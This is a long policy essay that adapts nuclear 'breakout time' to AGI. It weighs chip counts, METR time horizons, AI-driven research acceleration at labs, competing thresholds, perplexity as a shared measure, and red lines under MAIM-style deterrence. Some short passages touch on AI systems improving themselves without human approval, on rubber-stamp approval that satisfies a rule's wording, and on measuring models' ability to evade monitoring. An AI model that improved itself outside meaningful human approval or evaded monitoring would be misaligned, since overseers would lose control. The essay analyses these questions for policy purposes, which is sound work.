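The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited everything in this formula that Iran controlled. Iran could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, which did roughly 0.9 SWU a year each, or about 4,550 together. It could keep only 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which had already taken about 950 SWU to enrich. The remaining 4,450 SWU would have taken those centrifuges just under 12 months. The negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year, up from the two or three months that American officials estimated before the deal.

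The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. It installed faster centrifuges, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60%. Most of the work of enrichment is done at low concentrations, so producing 42 kilograms of uranium at 60% takes more than nine tenths of the work needed for a significant quantity. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days.

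Some critics thought breakout time overstated the danger because it covers only the production of enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. A country still has to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape it, build the explosives that compress it and fit the result to a missile, which might take from a few months to more than a year. Other critics worried that the measure missed secret sites. Iran had started building its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow in secret, and a government might prefer to "sneak out" at a hidden plant while inspectors watched the declared one.

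These errors run in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. A short breakout time also does not show that a government intends to break out. For years before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran was within weeks of being able to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, but it did not do so.

### How long is long enough

A long breakout time reassures a rival only if the rival could notice a breakout and stop it before it succeeded. In the worst case, the breakout begins the day after an inspection. It then runs unseen until the next one, and continues while the rival interprets the evidence, decides what to do and acts. If *B* is breakout time, *I* the interval between checks and *R* the response time, the condition is

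*B* > *I* + *R*.

Under the Iran deal, inspectors could visit Natanz daily and electronic monitors tracked the level of enrichment, so *I* was close to zero and the other powers had most of a year to respond. With a breakout time of 12 days, even weekly checks would leave five days for everything else.

The condition assumes that every check works. If each check detects a breakout only half the time, four checks in a row would catch about 94% of breakouts, since all four would miss only one in sixteen. With monthly checks and a three-month response time, the breakout time a rival needs would then rise from four months to seven.

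A rival can compensate for a short breakout time by cutting its response time, but this makes mistakes more likely. The rival has to prepare the sabotage in advance, give its leaders less time to catch an error like the one about the Chinese ship, and perhaps skip the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder, which serve as warnings.

### The inputs for AI

Published proposals contain parts of a breakout calculation for AI. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* estimates how many chips inspectors would have to sample to detect a forbidden training run of a given size. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on similar reasoning when they suggest earlier red lines with wider margins in case a recursion turns out to be fast. Neither gives a figure for how far a country is from AGI.

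One way to build such a figure starts from a relation that Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses for AI progress in general. Capability depends on "effective compute", which is the computing power spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The time for a training run that reaches the threshold is then

computation needed with today's methods ÷ (number of chips × useful output of each × gain in algorithmic efficiency).

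Breakout time for AI depends on chips, much as nuclear breakout time depends on centrifuges. Suppose that a threshold model would need 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, and that a program has 600,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would take about 16 months. If researchers doubled the algorithms' efficiency, it would take eight months. If the government also doubled the number of chips by taking over those that serve customers, it would take four. From outside, the data centers might look much the same in all three cases.

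The first input is therefore every suitable chip the government could seize, including those now in commercial use. A country that counted only the chips in its current training runs would overstate its breakout time.

Training time is only part of breakout time. Developers also have to prepare the run, train the model further afterwards and test it, and they may need months of research before they know what to train. A government in a hurry could cut the testing, but it couldn't be sure of shortening the research, because nobody can predict how long a missing idea will take to find.

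Algorithmic efficiency is the least visible input, since a discovery that halves the computation needed can fit in a short document. It also spreads easily, because a country that steals a rival's training method or finished model gets the benefit of the work at once, whereas uranium has to be enriched kilogram by kilogram. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if an American company soon trained an AI system able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model.

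The remaining input is the gap between the models a company has released and the better ones it uses internally. This gap resembles the stock of enriched uranium in the nuclear formula, because it is work already done when a breakout starts. If the best internal model is four months ahead of the best public one, an estimate of breakout time based on public models is about four months too long.

### A worked example with time horizons

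Nobody knows how much computation AGI would need, so an alternative is to start from measured performance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. The professionals know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours.

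In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. If two states set their threshold at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, a model would need 2.63 more doublings to reach it. That would take about 9.5 months at that rate, or about 4.7 months if progress became twice as fast.

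This calculation illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The one-month threshold is arbitrary; a threshold of one working year (2,000 hours) would give about 22 months. The 9.5-month figure only approximates a breakout time, because it assumes the ordinary pace of progress, while a country attempting a breakout would concentrate its resources. The faster case crudely accounts for this by doubling the speed of the measured trend, which already includes any acceleration that has reached public models.

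The result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individuals would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

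| Assumption changed | Months to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| None (27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months) | 9.5 |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 11.3 |
| Current horizon 2.3 times shorter | 13.8 |
| Current horizon 2.3 times longer | 5.1 |
| Progress twice as fast | 4.7 |
| Best internal model one doubling ahead | 5.9 |
| Internal model one doubling ahead, and progress twice as fast | 2.9 |

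A rival whose monthly checks always work and whose response time is three months needs a breakout time above four months, which every row except the last provides. If its checks worked only half the time and it needed a breakout time of seven months, four of the seven rows would fall short. The same public figures can therefore reassure one government and alarm another, depending on what each assumes about internal models and how well it can monitor the program.

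Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models had passed this easy range before 2026, so it doesn't explain how fast they have improved recently. But nobody knows whether difficulty rises as steadily between 27 and 167 hours, and very few tasks of that length exist to test it.

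A test can also become too easy to measure the best models reliably. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Until it introduced harder tasks in November, it could tell that the best models were beyond a certain point, but not reliably how far beyond. A state relying on such a test to show its distance from a threshold would need to prepare tasks well above its models' current level before those models improved.

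### The missing significant quantity

The Iran calculation worked because everyone used roughly the same definition of a bomb's worth of uranium. Governments disputed Iran's intentions and the quality of the inspections, but they could agree on the arithmetic. AI has no agreed threshold. A horizon of one month, a fully automated research team and a system that outperforms people at everything are all candidates, and a program might be close to one and far from another.

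Because time horizons are measured in hours, they seem more like a significant quantity than they are. METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. AI may improve more slowly at work that requires judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a program's remaining obstacle to AGI is choosing the right research question, its standard time horizon could pass a month without the program getting much closer to AGI.

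*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that data on work inside the companies already show a large gap between benchmark and workplace performance. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. He also finds that the internal horizons grow more slowly, so the real delay would be longer. This is good evidence against treating a benchmark as a direct measure of what AI can do in an office or laboratory, but weaker evidence that a breakout would take long, because a government could build a crash project around work that suits the models.

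The criticisms of the Iranian breakout figure also apply to AGI. Stokes argues that turning AGI into military or economic power would take further time, just as enriched uranium must still be made into a weapon. A rival would therefore have longer to respond than the breakout figure suggests. But unreleased models and hidden chips, like a secret enrichment plant, could make the real breakout time shorter than the estimate. A rival that fears an intelligence recursion will give more weight to this second error, because it expects the later steps to go quickly once AI systems do the research.

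### When the program speeds itself up

AI models can help researchers find better algorithms, which produce better models that help even more, whereas enriching uranium does not make a centrifuge faster. An AI program's breakout time may therefore fall while someone is measuring it, and by more than the time that has passed.

The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds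 that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate has a wide margin of error. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A program that was two years from a threshold at the old pace would be about 22 months away with a speed-up of 1.1, and about eight months away with a speed-up of 2.9.

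Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and the other, training compute, was not growing any faster. If the two had contributed equally, algorithmic progress would have to triple to double the total. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

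Researchers' labor, in turn, is only one input to algorithmic progress, because they also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally and the supply of computing power stays on trend, labor has to increase by the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The calculation depends on a simple model, and the staff may overestimate their speed-up, but research labor matters for breakout because a company could multiply its effective supply without hiring anyone or building anything that a foreign government could photograph.

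Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models made that reading untenable. Well-informed outsiders were surprised too. Lifland and colleagues, who are professional AI forecasters, calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. A foreign intelligence service with no better information could have made the same error.

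METR and Anthropic did not entirely agree even when they had much of the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets another threshold at progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Such a threshold measures the speed of progress, so a rival could not use it to work out how far the program still was from AGI.

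In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

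Both October findings may be right, since the companies measured progress with different indexes and may have automated their research to different degrees. The 88% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a researcher can steer every change and still work several times faster. But a rival government has no obvious reason to rely on the less alarming report. Google assessed itself, and Kavukcuoglu's later remark is evidence against its conclusion. Outsiders examined Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which it described as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The best evidence of a program's distance from the threshold may therefore also help a competitor reach it sooner.

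Measurement also takes time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60% during an eleven-week assessment, so the result is out of date when it appears. This limits how long any certificate of distance could stay valid.

If progress accelerates, projections based on today's pace overstate breakout time most for the states furthest from AGI. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, going from 27 to 167 hours would take about eight months instead of 9.5, and going from 27 to 2,000 hours would take about 13.5 months instead of 22. The second reduction is much larger because more of the doublings come later, when they are faster. A state far from AGI therefore cannot reassure others simply by projecting today's pace.

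A country may do better to cite a limit that does not depend on the pace of research, such as its number of chips. In the earlier example, 600,000 chips needed 16 months for the threshold run. A country with 60,000 would need about 13 years, and even if its researchers made the algorithms ten times more efficient, it would still need 16 months. That would satisfy the rival that needs seven months' warning. The same tenfold gain would leave the country with 600,000 chips less than two months from the end of its run. Scarce hardware can support a country's claim that it is far from AGI even when nobody trusts the estimate of research speed, provided that the rival believes the chip count is complete and that the country cannot rent or steal more chips.

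## What counts as the threshold, and what happens when states disagree

Breakout time is how long a program would take to reach a threshold, so two governments that agree about every chip and test result can still disagree about how close the program is to danger if they use different thresholds. Writers on the subject use at least five.

| Threshold | When a program crosses it | Why a rival might choose it |
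|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Its AI performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks | This is the usual meaning of AGI, and rapid economic growth could follow |
| Automated researcher | Its AI could replace the best human AI researchers | Progress could soon become much faster |
| Intelligence recursion | Its AI systems are building their successors without people | A small lead could become permanent |
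| Superintelligence | Its AI vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks | The owner could dominate other states, or lose control |
| Usable military advantage | Its AI gives the armed forces something that would change the outcome of a war | This threatens the rival most directly |

In RAND's 2025 collection of commissioned papers, the editors let each author choose a definition of AGI. Even a single company may use more than one threshold. OpenAI distinguishes an automated research "intern" from a full automated AI researcher, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target for each in October 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A foreign intelligence officer who heard that OpenAI had "automated research" would need to know which of the two it had.

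Programs won't necessarily cross the thresholds in the order the table lists them. An AI system might be good enough at finding software flaws to threaten an enemy's military networks while still being mediocre at most office work.

Recursion is also a different kind of threshold, because it depends on what a program does rather than what its AI can do. A company whose AI could replace its researchers would not have crossed the recursion threshold if it kept people in charge. But it could start a recursion whenever it chose, so its breakout time to that threshold would be close to zero.

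### One program at three distances

The choice of threshold affects when states would expect it to be crossed. Three governments could start from the same time horizon of 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months, and would still expect different dates if one set the threshold at a task of one working week, another at one working month and the third at one working year.

| Threshold | Doublings needed from 27 hours | Months at that pace |
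|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.57 | 2 |
| 167 hours | 2.63 | 9.5 |
| 2,000 hours | 6.21 | 22 |

The longest of these distances is eleven times the shortest. Different assumptions about measurement, hidden models and the speed of progress gave estimates for the 167-hour threshold ranging from 2.9 to 13.8 months, a factor of about five. Governments could therefore settle all their technical disputes and still have a larger disagreement about which threshold to use.

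Suppose a country honestly reports that it is 22 months from AGI, which it defines as a horizon of 2,000 hours. Its rival has set the threshold at 40 hours, because it fears that AI able to do a week's work could already speed up research dangerously. The country is only two months from that threshold. If the rival asks how the country defines AGI, the answer will alarm it, because two months is too short a time to detect a breakout and respond. If the rival doesn't ask, it will relax, then see the program pass 40 hours two months later. It will probably decide that the report was a lie and ignore the next one.

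The opposite error is possible too. A company that wants investment or government support has a reason to choose an easy definition and announce that it has reached AGI. A foreign government with a much higher threshold might take the announcement literally and attack a program that it would have tolerated if it had known the facts.

A state's report of its distance from a threshold therefore reassures a rival only if the threshold is the rival's own. The state could partly avoid this problem by publishing the underlying measurement, here the 27-hour time horizon, so that each rival can work out the distance for itself. But this helps only rivals whose thresholds use the same scale, because nobody knows how to convert a time horizon into a distance from, for example, a usable military advantage.

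### The dispute over recursion as a red line

Hendrycks and Khoja would set the main threshold at recursion, when AI research becomes fully autonomous. This is more specific than "AGI", and they accept that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would mean too little to shape a rival's expectations. They think a state would clearly be justified in disrupting a huge fleet of AI systems that was building the next generation by itself. They would deliberately leave some ambiguity around the threshold. States could start with a loose warning and clarify it in talks as the technology develops. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

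They compare such warnings to legal terms like "reasonable", which constrain people's behavior although no statute defines them exactly. But courts apply these terms in public, guided by earlier cases. No court would settle disputes between Washington and Beijing, so each government would interpret the threshold for itself, probably in secret and in a hurry. Sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. If covert sabotage ruins a training run, the developers may blame a technical fault and carry on. Even if they recognize the sabotage, they may not know which of their projects provoked it.

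David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a red line at recursion would come too late. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. Under the conditions he takes from deterrence theory, a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line, and its rival must be able to explain the line clearly and monitor it.

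Recursion is very hard to monitor. A data center where AI writes software by itself is doing ordinary commercial work, but its owner could switch it to AI research with little warning. The owner could also use what strategists call salami slicing, handing research over to AI one task at a time so that no single step seems to justify an attack.

Abecassis considers moving the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible, but finds problems there too. AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a model built for programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly how good their next model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training. A foreign government would have to follow all this from a distance. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of attack to give a state enough leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this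 circular, because the state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

He would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty with a similar aim, which would halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications available.

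If the threshold were set early, as a limit on chips, a government would less often attack a program that had not crossed it, because inspectors can count chips far more reliably than they can tell whether AI is doing research by itself. But many programs over the limit would be harmless, since the same hardware can run customer-service chatbots. A government that feared superintelligence would therefore be more likely to destroy a harmless program, even if it had counted the chips correctly.

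The choice between the lines depends largely on how long a recursion would take. Rivals could wait for it to begin if it took a year, but not if it took weeks. The evidence from 2026 supports Abecassis at least on salami slicing. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while people were still directing the research, so some of what states fear from a recursion could arrive before one starts.

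### Whether a single threshold will appear

Mazarr, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, doubts there will be an obvious point at which to draw a line. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. He argues that in biology and strategic decision-making, causes are so tangled and chance matters so much that even great intelligence would not bring quick results. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. He also expects developers to need new methods beyond today's language models, which would make progress more uneven. In his view, no state would face a single moment at which its rival gained an absolute advantage, and leaders who understood this would be less tempted to attack.

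Some American policymakers have moved toward a similar view of the threshold, though they are more worried about the consequences. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports on a meeting of experts and officials that included two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The participants found the concept of AGI contested and thought the risks would grow as systems became more capable and autonomous, rather than only after a single technological milestone.

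Gradual progress would weaken the motive for a deliberate preventive war but do less to prevent a mistaken attack. If the danger has no obvious starting point, a nervous government can't be sure that a program is still safe, and could interpret almost any advance as the decisive one. Mazarr accepts that leaders might do this if they expected a sudden change, and that a single profound threshold could overturn his argument if one did appear.

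Kreps wants a faster, more open race to shorten this period of uncertainty. In the RAND collection, she compares the period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The openness she wants includes published test results and disclosures about models and the scale of computing, but she does not ask for inspections or for companies to release their models. She believes that AGI, once it exists, could help rivals avoid misreading each other by simulating how a crisis might develop.

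As evidence that speed makes companies careless, Brundage notes that they sometimes used to hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Rapid progress could also persuade a government that it had only weeks to prevent a permanent defeat. During the Cold War, states had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build diplomatic and military contacts. Brundage proposes that states agree on safety and security standards, verify compliance and give each other incentives to take part.

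They disagree mainly about whether a race can be both fast and open. Kreps assumes a moderate level of transparency from the start, although she admits that a state could fall behind by disclosing more than its rival. RAND's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely. Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Anthropic withheld much of METR's most informative evidence because it could help competitors, but OpenAI published a sensitive measure of its progress despite the same risk. Neither company disclosed enough to show how close it was to a recursion, so Brundage's argument is better supported so far.

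Kreps and Brundage also had very different dates in mind. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Part of the gap comes from their definitions. Brundage leaves robots out of his prediction, while Kreps requires a system that reasons, learns and plans autonomously across many fields, including strategy. In a much more recent forecast, made in November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues think that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

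METR's measurements since 2025 support the shorter forecasts, though they mostly cover tasks whose answers a computer can check. The spread of dates itself makes reassurance harder. A government that sincerely believed the longer forecasts could tell a rival that AGI was decades away, and a rival that used Brundage's definition would think that government was lying or incompetent.

### How definitions changed the advice in an exercise

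RAND's Two Moonshots exercise gives some evidence of how this would affect decisions. In the scenario, China has a crash program and an American company claims to have reached AGI. Players advised an imaginary president in sessions of about two hours. RAND ran the exercise six times. According to Girven, who described the program on RAND's behalf, it was one of nine scenarios, which RAND had run a total of 52 times.

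RAND found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who gave more weight to AI's dangers for humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

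All of these players had read the same reports. More intelligence about the Chinese program would not have settled their disagreement, which was about what the program would produce if it succeeded. The exercise was small, and some players may have chosen a definition that suited the policy they already preferred, but real officials could do that too. If the meaning of AGI is open, advisers who want an attack can use an alarming definition, and they will want to skip the usual procedures that might catch the error.

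### Chinese views of the threshold

American analysts often compare US and Chinese progress toward AGI as if both countries were on the same path. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, compares them this way on current technology, infrastructure and national ambition (SCSP, 2025). Ambition is the hardest to compare because Chinese official documents mostly set no capability threshold.

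In April 2023, China's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes ordinary chatbots. Translating it as "AGI" may make an industrial policy look like the kind of bid for AGI that MAIM's supporters want to deter. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 measured success by adoption, with targets of more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications.

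Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step toward superintelligence. An American analyst could therefore support opposite conclusions by quoting the state's plans or the companies' speeches.

Chinese scientists have endorsed something close to the recursion line. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers from China and Western countries, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, agreed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses this proposal and warns that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. A person who approves a thousand changes an hour without reading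 them might satisfy the wording. The scientists did not speak for their governments, but their agreement shows that experts from China and the West can accept the same line.

Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect an approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They think that applying and spreading AI matters as much as having the best model. China's official plans match this view, but they are weak evidence of what its leaders fear, because they describe what China wants from its own AI. The threshold for an attack depends on which American AI capabilities China could not tolerate, and a government with such a threshold might well keep it secret. An American president who wanted to reassure Beijing would therefore have to guess which threshold to report America's distance from.

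### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that all AI developers could use to set limits on their own progress, so that capabilities would not advance faster than safety methods. A shared measure could also help governments compare how far national programs are from the AGI threshold.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining alone.

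To calculate it, researchers look at the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose these probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three tokens. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

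−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

This gives about 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.92 for the better one.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for log-perplexity as the measure and published the company's scores since GPT-3.5. He regards the ability to predict text as the source of most of a model's intelligence. He expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better.

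Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

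Perplexity has an advantage over a count of chips because it improves with more efficient algorithms as well as with more hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports it as one measure among several and quotes a commenter from METR who prefers it to computing power for this reason.

OpenAI's scores also show that a reassuring trend can change quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, scored about 0.876. Going from that score to 0.7 would take eight years at the old pace and under 14 months at the new one. A foreign government that used the trend in January 2026 to estimate OpenAI's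 distance from the threshold would have been badly wrong by the summer. The change is also a problem for Mazarr's gradualism, because progress made in small steps can still suddenly become seven times as fast.

Perplexity is harder to compare between companies than to track within one. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, though it predicted the word no better. A simple limit on perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to danger than equally capable OpenAI models.

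Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but objected mainly that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, includes his supporting figures, which compare each model's log-perplexity with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

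| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same log-perplexity but rose from 130 to 140 on the index. Kaplan adds that a company could change its score by choosing different training data or a different test format, and that a cap on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

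Perplexity can also favor a model that is less confident in its errors over one that is right more often. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 49% and an incorrect one 51%, its top guess is always wrong, yet its perplexity is only about 2. A model that gives the correct token 90% half the time and 5% the other half guesses right half the time, but its perplexity is about 4.7. This example is extreme, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

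These objections rule out perplexity as the only measure of distance. A state could truthfully report a log-perplexity well short of the limit while reinforcement learning pushed its models past the threshold its rival feared. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is much closer to the recursion line. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

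Even a company's report on its own threshold can be easy to misread. Anthropic can meet its threshold for accelerated AI research through either observed or expected progress. When it announced in November that it had met the threshold, it said it was not relying on "what we have observed from current models". A foreign official who read only that Anthropic had met the threshold might think its current models were already known to meet it.

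A company's statement about when it expects to cross a threshold would be more useful for reassurance than a statement that it has not crossed it yet, because it may still cross it next month. If the company says it does not expect to cross the threshold for a year, that gives some indication of its breakout time. But the value of such a statement depends on how well the company can forecast, and the acceleration at Anthropic surprised even professional forecasters.

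### Vague lines and precise lines

Ambiguity helps to deter a deliberate bid, because a state that does not know exactly where its rival will act has to leave a margin. Hendrycks and Khoja's example of cyberattacks on the American power grid works this way. But when a grid fails, everyone can see it, and Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point about the clear red line of a nuclear attack. The ambiguity in these cases is about how the victim will respond. With AI, states would also be uncertain whether the event that triggers the response had occurred.

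That second uncertainty leads to mistaken attacks. If the line is vague, an accused state does not know what it has to disprove, and its accuser can redefine the line to fit whatever evidence it has. A precise line gives both states the same question to answer.

However, the line can be no more precise than the measurement. Suppose two states agree to limit time horizons to 167 hours, but each state's measurement of the other's horizon may be too high by a factor of 2.3, the possible error in METR's estimates. A program with a true horizon of 73 hours could appear to have crossed the line. Starting from 27 hours, a program would reach 73 in about five months, more than four months before it reached 167. A state would have to treat 73 hours as the limit or risk an attack while keeping to the agreement.

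A precise line is also dangerous if a government has promised to attack whenever a rival crosses it, because the government might then attack to protect its reputation even if it believed the rival's program was harmless. Leaders could avoid this by demanding an explanation when a rival crosses the line and leaving it ambiguous whether they would use force. They could set such a line early, as Abecassis wants, because demanding an explanation by mistake does much less harm than attacking by mistake. The accused state would then have to show that its program lacks the capability its rival fears.

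## Proving that a dangerous capability does not exist

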